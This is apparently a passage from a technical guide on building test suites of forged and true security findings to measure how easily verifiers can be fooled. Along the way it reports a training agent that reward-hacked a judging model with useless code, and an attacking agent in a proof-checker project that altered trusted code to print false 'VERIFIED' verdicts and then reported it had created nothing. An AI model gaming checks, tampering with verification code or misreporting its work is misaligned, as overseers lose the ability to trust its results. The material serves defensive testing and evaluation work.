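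A check by ordinary code is harder to fool with persuasive wording, provided the code examines the software and not the finder's description of it. VERA's code-based checks are unaffected by how convincing an explanation sounds, but they cover only five types of memory and resource flaws in C and C++. They also work on excerpts, so they cannot determine what a function outside the excerpt does. Rerunning the PoC in a clean copy of the target gives the judge stronger evidence, but it requires building and running the software.

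A program's output can also mislead a judge if a model has to interpret it. The most successful defence in Thornton's study was to give the reviewer warnings from a conventional code-analysis tool and ask it to verify them. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models recovered 27 of the 57 misses. But every sample contained a real flaw, so the experiment did not test how a model handles a false warning. Such tools often produce false alarms, and a warning about a dangerous-looking line is itself a claim that the code is vulnerable. Developers should test the same prompt on safe code with false warnings before relying on it in a verifier.

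## How to build a bypass test suite

A *bypass suite* is a fixed set of false findings, each built to defeat a particular check, that a tester runs alongside true findings. The ideas come from faked exploits and persuasive reports. The tester has to turn each idea into a case that someone else can repeat and whose result has only one explanation.

### What a test case contains

Suppose version 2.0 of the manuals application lets visitors read any file on the server, and version 2.1 fixes the flaw. A true finding names version 2.0 and includes a working request and the server's reply. If the tester changes only the version in the claim, from 2.0 to 2.1, the finding becomes false. The table lists what the tester should record.

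| Part of the case | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In version 2.1 with default settings, a visitor without an account can read any file on the server |
| Evidence bundle, meaning everything the verifier receives with the claim | The request, the server's reply and the finder's written report |
| The one thing made false | The reply came from version 2.0 |
| Label and its basis | False: the tester sent the request to both versions, and only 2.0 returned the file |
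| Check expected to reject it | Rerun against the version named in the claim |
| Matching true finding | The same material with version 2.0 in the claim |

If a verifier accepts a case in which only one thing was changed, the tester can tell which check is probably missing or broken. If the tester had also mistyped the request, the verifier could reject the case for that error without ever checking the version. For a similar reason, the tester records which check should reject the case. If the verifier rejects it because the test server failed to start, no bypass has occurred, but the tester still doesn't know whether a rerun would catch the wrong version.

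Each test case's correct label should be stored separately from the verifier's verdict. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this in tests of reward checkers, programs that score a model's answers during training. A buggy checker can reward the model for wrong answers, much as a bypassed verifier credits a finder for a false finding. Each of Ray's cases carries its correct label, and a separate record with the same case number holds the checker's name, version and verdict, and whether it could read the input.

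A weak verifier can look perfect if the test labels come from the verifier itself. This happened in the closest published study to a bypass test, *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026). Fujiyama and Shamim attacked a tool that tests web services and confirms its own findings, and they could forge the evidence for nine of its 15 confirmation rules. Their 39 "true" findings were ones the tool's rules had confirmed, so the original rules automatically scored 100% on them. Fujiyama and Shamim acknowledge this weakness and have prepared 50 cases for experts to label without seeing the tool's conclusions, but the experts have not labeled them yet.

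### Why the suite needs true findings

Ray found a program that would pass a suite of false findings by rejecting everything. Jsonschema, a widely used program that checks whether data has the right structure, accepted none of 80 false cases, but only because it could not read them, so the result did not show how well it detects false content. A few true cases in the same format would have exposed the problem, because jsonschema would have rejected those too.

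It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and test only on correct cases. In another of Ray's tests, a lenient checker accepted all 20 short programs it judged, although 16 were wrong. It would have scored 100% if tested only on the four correct programs.

In a bypass test suite, true findings serve as *controls* that show whether a stricter check also rejects legitimate findings. Fujiyama and Shamim replaced the tool's original policy with one that accepted a finding only if the decisive value was out of the attacker's reach or if two separate signals supported it. Across 1,932 forged responses, the attacker's success rate fell from 97% to 0%. But the new policy confirmed only seven of the 39 findings that counted as true, because the other 32 had each produced just one signal.

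Five hand-made true findings, one for each type of signal, did not reveal this loss because the old and new policies both accepted all five. At least some controls should therefore come from real findings, with the gaps and oddities of real evidence.

Fujiyama and Shamim recovered the lost findings by adding a third verdict that sends doubtful cases to a person. The attacker's success rate stayed at 0%, and the tool no longer missed any of the 39. They write that such referrals happen only under attack. By their own figures, though, the tool confirmed 18% of the true findings and referred the rest, so a person would still have to review about four out of five. The tester needs to record referrals of both true and false findings, or the results will omit this review work.

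Two further controls help show that the forgery caused the acceptance. Before forging anything, Fujiyama and Shamim checked that the verifier rejected the original evidence. When they applied their method to public templates for security scanners, they excluded 121 rules that had already fired on harmless placeholder text. They also tested deleting part of a response without adding anything forged, because losing evidence can change a verdict too. Deletion alone did not change the verdict for any of the 16 rules they tested this way.

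### Where the cases come from

Past incidents are the most realistic source of test cases. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of the airtight hatchway* (2026) describes a report that a program disclosed information when an administrator ran it. The program opened whatever file the administrator named and read from it before reporting a format error. The report listed several apparent faults, including that the program did not block `..` (the parent folder) or restrict files to an approved location. These would be serious in a public web page, but an administrator can normally read the files anyway.

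*AI Pentesting Without the Noise* (Conde, 2025) gives two examples from Ethiack, the company behind EthiBench. Its finder reported that it had planted a script in Jenkins, a program for building and testing software, but the logs showed only that it had seen text already there. It also inferred a server-side request forgery from varying response times and permissive redirects, without reaching any internal system. Ethiack's own verifier rejected both findings, so a tester who borrows them still needs labels from another source.

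Warnings from conventional code-analysis tools are another source of false findings. Ding and colleagues describe agents that rewrite low-confidence warnings as fluent, rigorous-looking reports. A tester can do the same with warnings that developers have already investigated and dismissed.

Past incidents reflect the finders that produced them, and those finders change quickly, as the reports to curl showed. If a language model acts as the judge, its training data may also include a well-known report and the maintainers' reply, so it could reject the finding from memory.

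A tester can create fresher cases by changing true findings in controlled ways, as in the two-version example and SmartPoC's test with repaired contracts. The same method can produce more controls. Renaming the variables in a working exploit should not change the verdict, but replacing its target with a repaired copy should.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested their verifier in both directions. Gaia2 is a Meta benchmark in which AI agents do tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as answering emails and booking cabs. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a correct sequence written by people. It uses exact checks for details such as which email the agent answered, and a language model to check free text.

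The researchers altered the correct sequences in ways they knew would keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked whether the verdict changed accordingly. For instance, swapping two independent actions should not change the verdict, but answering the wrong email should.

Such tests cover only the mistakes that the tester thinks of. An agent trained with this verifier as its source of reward found a different kind. In search tasks, where it only had to send the user an answer, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information, and the judging model accepted it. The researchers then added a check on the message's style, which stopped the trick in later training runs.

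Froger and colleagues note that their altered sequences might not resemble what real agents do, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. Of the runs that their verifier accepted, 99% had succeeded, compared with 53% for a language model that judged each run as a whole.

A tester can get many realistic errors without writing each one by using a deliberately unreliable finder. Ethiack built one, called Hallucinbot, in August 2025. According to Conde, the company made its usual finder worse by switching to less stable language models, weakening important instructions in the prompt and increasing the randomness of the output. Different combinations of these changes produced three variants. Ethiack compared their results with and without its verifier on the cross-site scripting samples in the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of web test cases labeled as vulnerable or secure.

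Ethiack left the verifier unchanged for this experiment, so it could not tune the verifier to Hallucinbot's particular mistakes. But it published the results only as charts, without a table of how many false findings each variant produced or how many the verifier accepted. Conde calls the verifier effective but not foolproof.

The benchmark's labels may also be too coarse. They record only whether a sample is vulnerable, so a tester who relies on them would miss bypasses in which the finder reports a real flaw but invents the evidence for it.

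Random error is a weaker test than a deliberate attack. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of false findings. An unreliable finder will get about one in 100 past it, then keep making unrelated mistakes. An *adaptive attacker*, who adjusts each new attempt based on the verifier's responses, has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and can then repeat whatever worked.

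Ray's experiments show how quickly this can happen with a weak checker. The checkers had deliberate bugs and judged mathematical answers, commands to other software and short programs. In the first round of attacks, between 51% and 89% of the cases exposed a bug, depending on the type of task. Ray then varied the successful cases, and in the next round 100% exposed a bug. Because these cases all came from successful attacks, the result shows that the weaknesses survived rewording, not that the checkers accepted everything. In a separate test with a fixed pool of answers, random search found a working attack on the mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

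An adaptive attacker can also shorten a successful forgery to the part that fools the verifier. Fujiyama and Shamim wrote six versions of a rule that looked for sensitive data in responses to visitors who had not logged in, then shortened each successful forgery as far as possible. Three characters, such as `otp` or `cvv`, were enough to fool the simplest versions. The sentence "no password is returned to the client" fooled both text-matching versions in 88% of cases. Two versions that looked for strings shaped like passwords resisted such sentences, but they flagged 66% and 79% of unaltered responses that should not have triggered an alarm.

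A shortened forged finding makes a good test case because little remains in it besides what fooled the verifier. To compare two verifiers, the tester can save the successful attacks as fixed cases and run them on both. The attacker's overall success is less useful for this comparison because the attacker may try different things against each verifier.

### Seventeen defects, fourteen successes

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026), by Philipp of the German security company secunet, gives the results of a suite of this form. The paper is about mathematical proof checkers, which, like verifiers of vulnerability reports, have to accept or reject evidence from an untrusted source.

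The evidence comes from *solvers*, programs that determine whether any combination of values satisfies a set of conditions. If one exists, the solver can display it for anyone to check. If the solver reports that none exists, there is no combination to check, and a wrong answer could lead an analyst to believe that a system has no route open to attackers. In that case, the solver can supply a proof, which a checker tests step by step.

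In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote the checkers and mathematically proved them sound. Other tools, written by the same agents but not proved correct, stopped agents from changing the specifications, skipping parts of the verification or faking tests. The suite attacked both the checkers and these other tools.

Philipp first asked AI agents to attack the system on their own, but their safety guardrails blocked or halted the work. He then used a fixed catalogue of deliberate defects that the project's coordinating agent wrote, with one defect for each attack variant. The ground truth came from outside the component under attack. For the false proofs, an independent solver confirmed that the conditions could be satisfied. For hidden instructions to skip verification, separate runs confirmed that the instructions took effect.

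| Type of attack | Defects tried | Accepted before fixes | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict printed by trusted code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error in translation between two tools | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |

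Before the fixes, 14 of 17 defects got through in the four types of attack that had any successes, and none got through afterwards. Over the whole table, the initial rate was 14 of 61, because the translation check had 39 cases and stopped them all. The overall rate depends heavily on how many cases of each type the tester writes. Philipp also reran 20,000 existing tests in which two programs had to interpret the same text identically, and found no disagreement.

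All 14 successful bypasses were against the protective tools, and most had simple causes. A guard stopped agents from changing a specification with editing tools but not with ordinary shell commands. A tool that searched for hidden instructions examined one line at a time, so it missed an instruction split over two lines. It also ignored a file with an unfamiliar extension. No tool checked for empty tests, skipped tests or tests that compared a file with itself.

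The false verdicts came from a change that one of the autonomous attackers made to the trusted code. The change let a setting make the program print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. In its final report, the attacker wrote that it had created nothing.

Philipp's first fix recorded a fingerprint of each trusted function and rejected any change to it. An outside reviewer then found two variants that passed this check. One of them put the harmful code in a helper function that had no fingerprint. The project now protects whole files. Both variants are among the three false verdicts in the table, so for them "before fixes" means before the final fix.

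Philipp warns that the last column shows only that the fixes stop these attacks, not that they would stop the next variant. The outside reviewer's success somewhat supports that warning. The same agent wrote the catalogue and coordinated the project, and Philipp lists as a limitation that such a catalogue contains only attacks someone could name.

The deliberate defects also failed to reveal one serious gap. The translation check stopped all 39 attacks, but no rule required anyone to run it. Agents ran it because it was in their instructions, and it had left out one of the three checkers. The coordinating agent discovered this by searching for every place that used the check. A tester should confirm that the product sends every finding through the verifier, because a suite that calls the verifier directly cannot detect findings that skip it.

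Philipp describes one more attack but did not build it. The proof checker's specification requires every proof it accepts to be correct, but doesn't require it to accept correct proofs. A checker with a hidden trigger could therefore reject correct proofs and still meet the specification. Apart from benchmark runs, only 14 worked examples tested whether the checker accepted what it should. A bypass suite without true findings would likewise fail to detect a verifier that rejects them.

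### A suite for file-read findings

This example applies the method to a verifier that uses a canary to confirm file-read findings about the manuals application. The finder submits a claim, a request and a log of the reply, and the verifier looks for the canary. The tester plants the canary where the test account can't reach it, as XBOW instructs its customers to do.

Version 2.0 has two real flaws, which serve as the controls. Its download page accepts the names of files outside the manuals folder. Its image preview, which fetches a picture from any address the visitor enters, also accepts the address of a file on the server. The preview flaw resembles a real case in which XBOW used a server-side request forgery to read files.

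Cases 1 to 7 claim that a visitor without an account can read any file through the download page of version 2.1, a claim that is no longer true. Case 8 adapts the report to Microsoft. In its configuration, only administrators can open the image preview, and the owner's policy lets them read every file.

| Case | Evidence | What is false | Check expected to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control A | A visitor's request to the download page of 2.0 returns the canary | Nothing | None: the verifier should accept |
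| Control B | A visitor's request to the image preview of 2.0 returns the canary | Nothing | None: the verifier should accept |
| 1 | A log with an invented code in the right format | Nobody read the canary | Comparison with the planted code |
| 2 | A log with the real canary, read from a copy on the finder's machine | The reply did not come from the server | Verifier sends the request itself |
| 3 | A request for an error page that displays the canary | The canary had leaked | Search of public pages before the test |
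| 4 | A search for the previous run's canary, which the results page repeats | The server returned the visitor's own words | New canary for each run |
| 5 | A request that reads the canary through another service on the server | The download page did not expose it | Network rule that opens only the application's port |
| 6 | A request with an administrator's login cookie | A visitor would not have the cookie | Verifier starts without cookies or passwords |
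| 7 | A request that works on the finder's copy of the application | The finder removed the file-name check | Verifier builds its own copy from the original code |
| 8 | An administrator's request to the image preview returns the canary | The administrator gained no new access | Written list of who may read which files |

Control A is the matching true finding for cases 1 to 7, and Control B is the one for case 8. Before cases 1 to 7, the tester sends Control A's request to version 2.1 without any forgery. The verifier should reject it. If it does not, later acceptances may have a cause other than the forged evidence.

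The simplest canary verifier only searches the attached log. If the canary stays the same between runs, this verifier should reject case 1 and accept the other seven cases and both controls. A verifier that sends the request itself would also reject case 2. Each of the remaining six cases needs another check, and the tester can turn these checks on one at a time to see how much each helps. Ray did this with a checker for commands sent to other software, and its false acceptances fell from 437 of 500 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and then 0. In the same experiment, one of the checks added to the mathematics checker made no difference.

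The controls can expose a fix that is too strict. If a developer tried to stop case 5 by accepting only requests to the download page, the verifier would reject Control B. Removing all cookies to stop case 6 is riskier, because the verifier would then miss real flaws that only logged-in customers can exploit, and neither control would reveal this. If the product should find such flaws, the suite needs a third control that uses an ordinary customer's account.

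None of these cases covers a dishonest server owner. The server holds the canary, so its owner could return the canary in reply to any request. Fujiyama and Shamim found that protections based on secrets can work against an outsider who controls only the server's responses, but fail if the attacker controls the server. The tester should therefore write down who the attacker is and what they control. Eight cases are enough to show which checks are missing, but far too few to estimate a bypass rate.

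### Running the suite and keeping it current

Each case should start from a clean copy of the target with a new canary. If the altered application from case 7 were still running when the next case began, a false finding could become true without the tester noticing. Philipp ran all attacks in a separate work area and confirmed that the installed programs, main code and protected specifications were identical before and after each run. The labels should be stored where neither the finder nor the verifier can read them.

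Testers can run forged servers on their own machines, so they do not have to attack any outside system. Fujiyama and Shamim did this to check that their results did not depend on stored data. Their tool fetched five forged responses over a local connection and confirmed three as vulnerabilities, although none disclosed anything.

Developers who know every test case may fix only those cases and not the underlying weakness. For case 4, they could block search requests that contain a canary, but the application might still repeat other text, such as a visitor's name. The tester should keep some variants of each attack secret and run them only after the developers think they have fixed the problem. Once a secret case has led to a repair, the tester can move it to the ordinary suite and write a replacement.

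The tester should also write down the expected results before running the secret cases. Fujiyama and Shamim did this for 16 rules from parts of the tool that they had not used to develop their method. They predicted from the code that an attacker could forge the evidence for 12 of the rules but not the other four, and stored a fingerprint of the predictions before writing any attacks. After one prediction proved wrong, they widened the attacker's powers to include inserting a line break. All 16 predictions were correct with the wider powers, compared with 13 under the original ones. They reported both figures, which lets readers judge how much the change helped.

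A result applies only to the versions of the verifier and suite that were tested. The verifier's version includes its language models, prompts, browser and settings as well as its code. When Fujiyama and Shamim varied which models sat on a panel of judges, the verdict changed for six of 34 findings, even though the evidence stayed the same. Asking the same judge again changed only 1.8% of verdicts. Repeating a test with the old model therefore does not reliably predict what a new one will do. If the tester corrects a label or replaces a case, the suite needs a new version number too, and the tester has to run the old verifier on the new suite before comparing scores.

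After every change to the verifier, the whole suite should run, including the controls and previously passed cases. Automating this is safer than relying on a written instruction. Philipp's project now blocks any change to a checker unless a report for that exact version shows every translation check succeeded. It also keeps a test for each gap the attacks revealed.

The program that runs the suite can also be faulty. In Philipp's project, one comparison examined no files because the file names were wrong. Two early tests read the result of a different command, so the checker seemed to report success for a proof it had rejected. A tester can catch many such errors by first running the suite on two dummy verifiers, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. On the file-read suite, the program should report eight bypasses and two accepted controls for the first dummy, and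 no bypasses or accepted controls for the second.

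## How to measure and report the results

A run of the file-read suite produces ten verdicts, eight on false findings and two on controls. If the verifier accepts four of the false findings, its bypass rate on that suite is 50%. A reader can conclude little from that figure alone, because different test cases could produce a rate of 10% or 90% for the same verifier.

### What to put in the report

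The table lists what the tester should state, with invented entries for a verifier that checks findings about the manuals application.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version 3.2, with the names of its models and its prompts, browser and settings |
| Suite | Version 1.4, with a fingerprint of the file that holds the labels |
| Attacker | Had read the verifier's documentation but not its code, saw each verdict, and had 20 attempts per attack |
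| False findings | For each attack class, the number of cases, bypasses and referrals to a person |
| True findings | For each type of vulnerability, the number accepted, rejected and referred |
| Repetition | Five runs of each case, with the number of cases whose verdict changed |
| Fixes | All results before and after the fixes, with the secret cases listed separately |

Engineers at Block, a payments company, have automated part of this record for code scanners. Their *Proof, Not Promises* describes benchmrk, a program that compares a scanner's output with a list of real vulnerabilities and decoys (safe code that looks vulnerable). It saves the version of the matching program and a fingerprint of the list with every score, and warns anyone who compares scores if either one differs. The engineers can also rescore old runs against a corrected list without running the scanners again.

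An overall score can hide missed vulnerabilities, as one of Block's experiments shows. The engineers ran each of three prompts three times with the same model on an application with 34 labelled entries. The default prompt had the best overall score, which combined the share of reports that were right with the share of vulnerabilities found. But it found only 92% of the 13 vulnerabilities that the engineers considered essential, while the other two prompts found all 13. The default prompt missed a flaw that lets attackers forge login tokens in at least one of its three runs and found it in at least one other, though Block's text and printed results disagree on how many. An engineer who ran the scanner only once could have concluded that it always found this flaw or that it never did.

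When a model is part of the verifier, verdicts can vary between runs, so the tester has to decide how to count a false finding that the verifier accepts in one run out of five. If an attacker can resubmit the finding, one acceptance is enough, and the case should count as a bypass. If the finder submits each finding only once, the average acceptance rate over all runs is more informative. The average is also usually the right figure for true findings, since an honest finder may get only one chance. Counting a true finding as accepted because one run in five accepted it would overstate how often the verifier accepts true findings.

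### Why a bypass rate is not a false-positive rate

The *false-positive rate* of a verifier in use is the share of incoming false findings that it accepts, which is the *f* in the base-rate calculation. A bypass rate is also the share of false findings that the verifier accepts, but the tester chose which ones to submit.

Suppose the verifier accepts four of the eight false findings in the file-read suite. The tester then adds 12 more findings with invented canaries, and the verifier rejects them all. The bypass rate falls from 50% to 20%, even though the verifier is the same. One large class with no successes lowered Philipp's overall rate in the same way.

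Reporting each attack class separately avoids this, and it also clarifies what is missing. If *w* is the share of incoming false findings that belong to a class and *b* is the share of that class that the verifier accepts, then

*f* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … , with one term for each class.

A suite can at best estimate the *b* values, the rates at which the verifier accepts each type of false finding. The *w* values, each type's share of the false findings submitted, depend on who is submitting them. Suppose the verifier rejects every false finding with an invented canary and accepts every one with a leaked canary. If 90% of an honest but careless finder's false findings contain invented canaries and 10% contain leaked ones, the overall acceptance rate *f* is 10%. An attacker who discovers that the verifier accepts leaked canaries will submit nothing else, which raises *f* to 100%.

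The bypass rate can be far higher than the false-positive rate because the tester builds cases to defeat particular checks. It can also be lower if real finders make mistakes that the tester did not think of. To measure the false-positive rate, a tester needs experts to label a random sample of the findings that the verifier receives in normal use, including those it rejects. The same sample would give the true-finding acceptance rate.

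Vendors and researchers often publish a third figure, the share of reported findings that turn out to be false. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested how well language models find vulnerabilities in a real program in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They could not calculate a false-positive rate because nobody knows how many places in a program a model could have wrongly reported but did not. Instead, they give a *false-report rate*, the share of reported findings that later review rejected, left uncertain or could not prove. That rate depends on both how many real vulnerabilities the finder proposes and how well anyone checks the findings, so it cannot be compared directly with a bypass rate.

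### What zero bypasses can show

A verifier that accepts none of the false findings in a suite may still accept others. If the cases are a random sample, a simple statistical method lets you calculate how high the verifier's error rate could be.

Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a false finding, and suppose that the results of different cases are independent. The probability that it rejects one case is 1 − *p*, so the probability that it rejects all *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

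(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a tester tries 60 false findings and the verifier accepts none, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the bypass rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no bypass in 60 cases.

Larger samples allow a shortcut. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications from an operation in a series of more than 30 patients.

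| Independent random cases, no bypasses | 95% upper limit | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To support an *f* of 0.1%, the lower rate in the base-rate example, a tester would need about 3,000 clean cases.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), an article on the statistics of events that have not yet happened, warns that a cautious upper limit can distort later calculations. In the base-rate example with one real candidate in 100, an *f* of 4.9% would mean that only about 16% of accepted findings are true, compared with 90% at an *f* of 0.1%. Zero bypasses in 60 cases is compatible with both rates, so a tester who used only the upper limit could wrongly reject a good verifier. The article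 recommends using all available information, which here could include what the tester knows from earlier versions, and stating the full uncertainty.

It is easy to build a suite whose cases are not independent. Suppose the 60 cases are 12 attacks with five variants each, differing only in wording or file names. If all five variants of an attack always succeed or fail together, four of them add no information. The tester then has 12 independent cases, and the limit is 22% instead of 4.9%. If the variants' results sometimes differ, the limit lies between those values. Running each of 12 cases five times does not produce 60 independent cases either, though it helps measure how much the verdicts vary.

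The calculation also requires correct labels, an unchanged verifier, and a defined group of false findings from which the tester drew at random. The eight file-read cases fail the last requirement because the tester picked them by hand, and no list of all possible false findings exists to draw from. If the verifier rejected all eight, the formula would give a limit of 31%, but that limit would not apply to any defined group of false findings. The tester should instead report "no bypasses in eight cases" and describe the cases.

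Results after a fix are even less like a random sample, because developers changed the verifier to stop those specific cases. Even if Philipp's three forged verdicts had been random and independent, zero successes in three after the fixes would still leave an upper limit of 63% on the success rate. Secret variants are better evidence that a fix works more broadly, though they aren't a random sample either, because the tester chose them.

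A tester can meet the requirements by sampling from a real collection, for example by drawing 300 reports at random from the false ones that a bug bounty received last year. If the verifier accepts none, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it accepts at most 1% of the false reports in that collection. That limit may not hold for reports from next year's finders, and it is even less likely to hold for someone who studies the verifier before writing a report.

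### How repeated attempts change the risk

A low chance of success per attempt offers limited protection from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63.4% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Repeated attempts can make a clean test result much less reassuring. Zero bypasses in 60 random cases is consistent with a true bypass rate of 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one bypass in 14 attempts.

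Whether attempts are independent depends on why the verifier makes mistakes. A judging model may accept a finding one time and reject the same finding the next. If it accepts a certain false finding 1% of the time, an attacker can keep resubmitting that finding without learning anything, and the calculation applies. Developers can block this by reusing the first verdict for identical submissions, but a small change in wording would get around the block.

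A verifier written as ordinary code usually gives the same verdict each time it checks the same finding. A 1% rate then means that it always accepts one false finding in 100 and always rejects the other 99. Resubmitting a rejected finding doesn't help, and 100 variants of it may all fail too, but a forgery that works once will keep working. An attacker who learns from each rejection can also find one that works much sooner than the calculation suggests.

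The tester should state how many attempts the attacker made and what the attacker saw after each one. It also helps to give the success rate for a single attempt and for the whole series. Galea Curmi and Wilde cite CVE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents exploit known vulnerabilities, as an example. CVE-Bench repeats each setting five times and reports success within one attempt and within five.

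### What a falling rejection rate means

Companies that run a verifier usually know how many findings it rejects, and they may treat a change in that number as a sign of progress. Cloudflare reports that its discovery system had produced 20,799 candidates by June 2026, of which about 12,057, or 58%, survived validation. The share rejected at the first validation stage fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to better background information from the agents that survey a codebase before the search for vulnerabilities.

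The two percentages do not add up to 100 because candidates can also be duplicates, need a person to reproduce them, or go to another process. Cloudflare tunes its finders to over-report, so it expects to reject many candidates.

Better background information may well have improved the finder, but the rejection rate would also fall if the verifier had become worse at spotting false findings. The table shows a simplified example with 100 candidates and a verifier that accepts every real finding.

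| | At first | Better finder | Weaker verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 60 | 89 | 60 |
| False findings | 40 | 11 | 40 |
| False findings rejected | 40 | 11 | 11 |
| False findings accepted | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Share of all candidates rejected | 40% | 11% | 11% |

In both of the last two columns, the verifier rejects 11 of 100 candidates and accepts the other 89. All 89 are real in the column with the better finder, but 29 of them are false in the column with the weaker verifier.

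A fixed bypass suite would help to tell these cases apart. Cloudflare could run the same false findings and controls through both the version of the verifier that rejected 40% of candidates and the one that rejected 11%. If the newer version accepted many more of the false findings, the verifier had probably become weaker. If the results were the same, the drop in the rejection rate more likely came from the finder.

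An old suite would also miss the problem if the finder's mistakes became more convincing, as happened with the reports to curl, while the verifier stayed the same. If the finder and the verifier also read the same survey of the codebase, an error in it could lead both to the same mistake, and the verifier would then reject fewer false findings. To check for this, the tester needs fresh cases, including a random sample of recently accepted findings that experts have labelled independently.

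Cloudflare's later stages provide some evidence. The surviving candidates and findings from another source made a pool of 13,841. Cloudflare removed 5,442 duplicates, and its second system set aside 1,154 findings, about 14% of the remainder, because they belonged to the wrong codebase, posed little risk or were otherwise unsuitable. That left 7,245 for its engineers. This evidence is inconclusive because some of the findings set aside were real but minor, some came from the other source, and the second system could have accepted false findings too.

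Cloudflare does not claim to know how many real vulnerabilities its system misses, since no one has a complete list of the bugs in its code. It tests each new prompt on a held-out codebase to see whether the prompt improves the search's coverage. A suite of true and false findings would allow a similar test of the verifier.

### When the scorer changes the score

A test's result can also depend on who or what decides whether each attack succeeded. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured this with Garak, a free tool that sends hostile prompts to a language model and reports how many attacks succeeded. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators judge success by looking for fixed words or patterns in the model's reply.

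The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 replies. They had each reply judged by both Garak's own evaluator and Grok 4.1, a language model given general instructions on what counts as a successful attack. The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 97% of replies in the "misleading" category and 1.3% in "continuation".

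To find out whether Garak's evaluators or Grok was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's evaluators 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. Garak's evaluators were still better in four categories, and replacing all of them with Grok gave slightly worse results than replacing only 17.

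These accuracy figures are rates of agreement with another model. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%, which is fairly good support, but it comes from one person who was not independent of the study. The researchers say that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. They calculated that range from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. It is a worst case because Grok's errors would partly cancel out if some counted failed attacks as successes and others did the reverse.

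Garak tests chatbots rather than security findings. A well-built bypass suite is less exposed to this problem because the tester fixes each case's label in advance and many verifiers return a plain "accept" or "reject". The problem remains if a model supplied the labels, or if the verifier answers in prose, such as "probably valid, but check the configuration", and a model has to decide whether that is an acceptance. In either case, the tester can have two evaluators score the same saved output, report how often they disagree, and have people settle the disputed cases.

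Ordinary code can also score results wrongly. After an outside researcher reported a cross-site scripting flaw, Block's engineers used benchmrk to check whether CodeQL would have caught it. All three of their CodeQL configurations scored zero. When the engineers read the output, they saw that CodeQL had found the flaw each time but had reported it in a shared helper file. Their list of correct answers named only the places that used the helper. They added the missing lines to the list, and all three configurations then scored 100% for that flaw, although CodeQL's output had not changed.

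The correction was reasonable, but it shows how much freedom a tester has after seeing the results. A tester who changes labels or matching rules should publish the scores under both the old and the new ones.

### What stricter checking costs

A developer can lower the bypass rate by making the verifier reject more findings. Two studies from October 2026 measured how many real findings this can discard.

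Galea Curmi and Wilde used a language model to scan about 150 files of a production program that passes requests to language models. After each scan, the model reviewed its own findings in a separate session and kept only those it judged true. During the review, it could read the source code but not run anything, and its instructions were to treat a finding as probably false if it could not construct a concrete attack.

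The researchers then checked the findings that 12 of the models had discarded over two runs each. A model from a different family reviewed the rejected findings, and an isolated test had to reproduce each problem before the researchers added it to their list of confirmed findings. Of the 1,232 findings that the models had explicitly rejected, 680 (55%) were true and therefore wrongly rejected, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain.

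The actual loss was smaller, because models often rejected one report of a problem but kept a duplicate. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 3,979 true findings kept and 455 lost, a loss of about 10%. These totals appear to include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. The software's maintainers did not make the final judgement, and Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that maintainers might consider some findings an acceptable risk.

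The models differed widely, as these five examples illustrate.

| Model | True findings kept after its own review | False-report rate for vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.0% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 77.4% | 5.5% |

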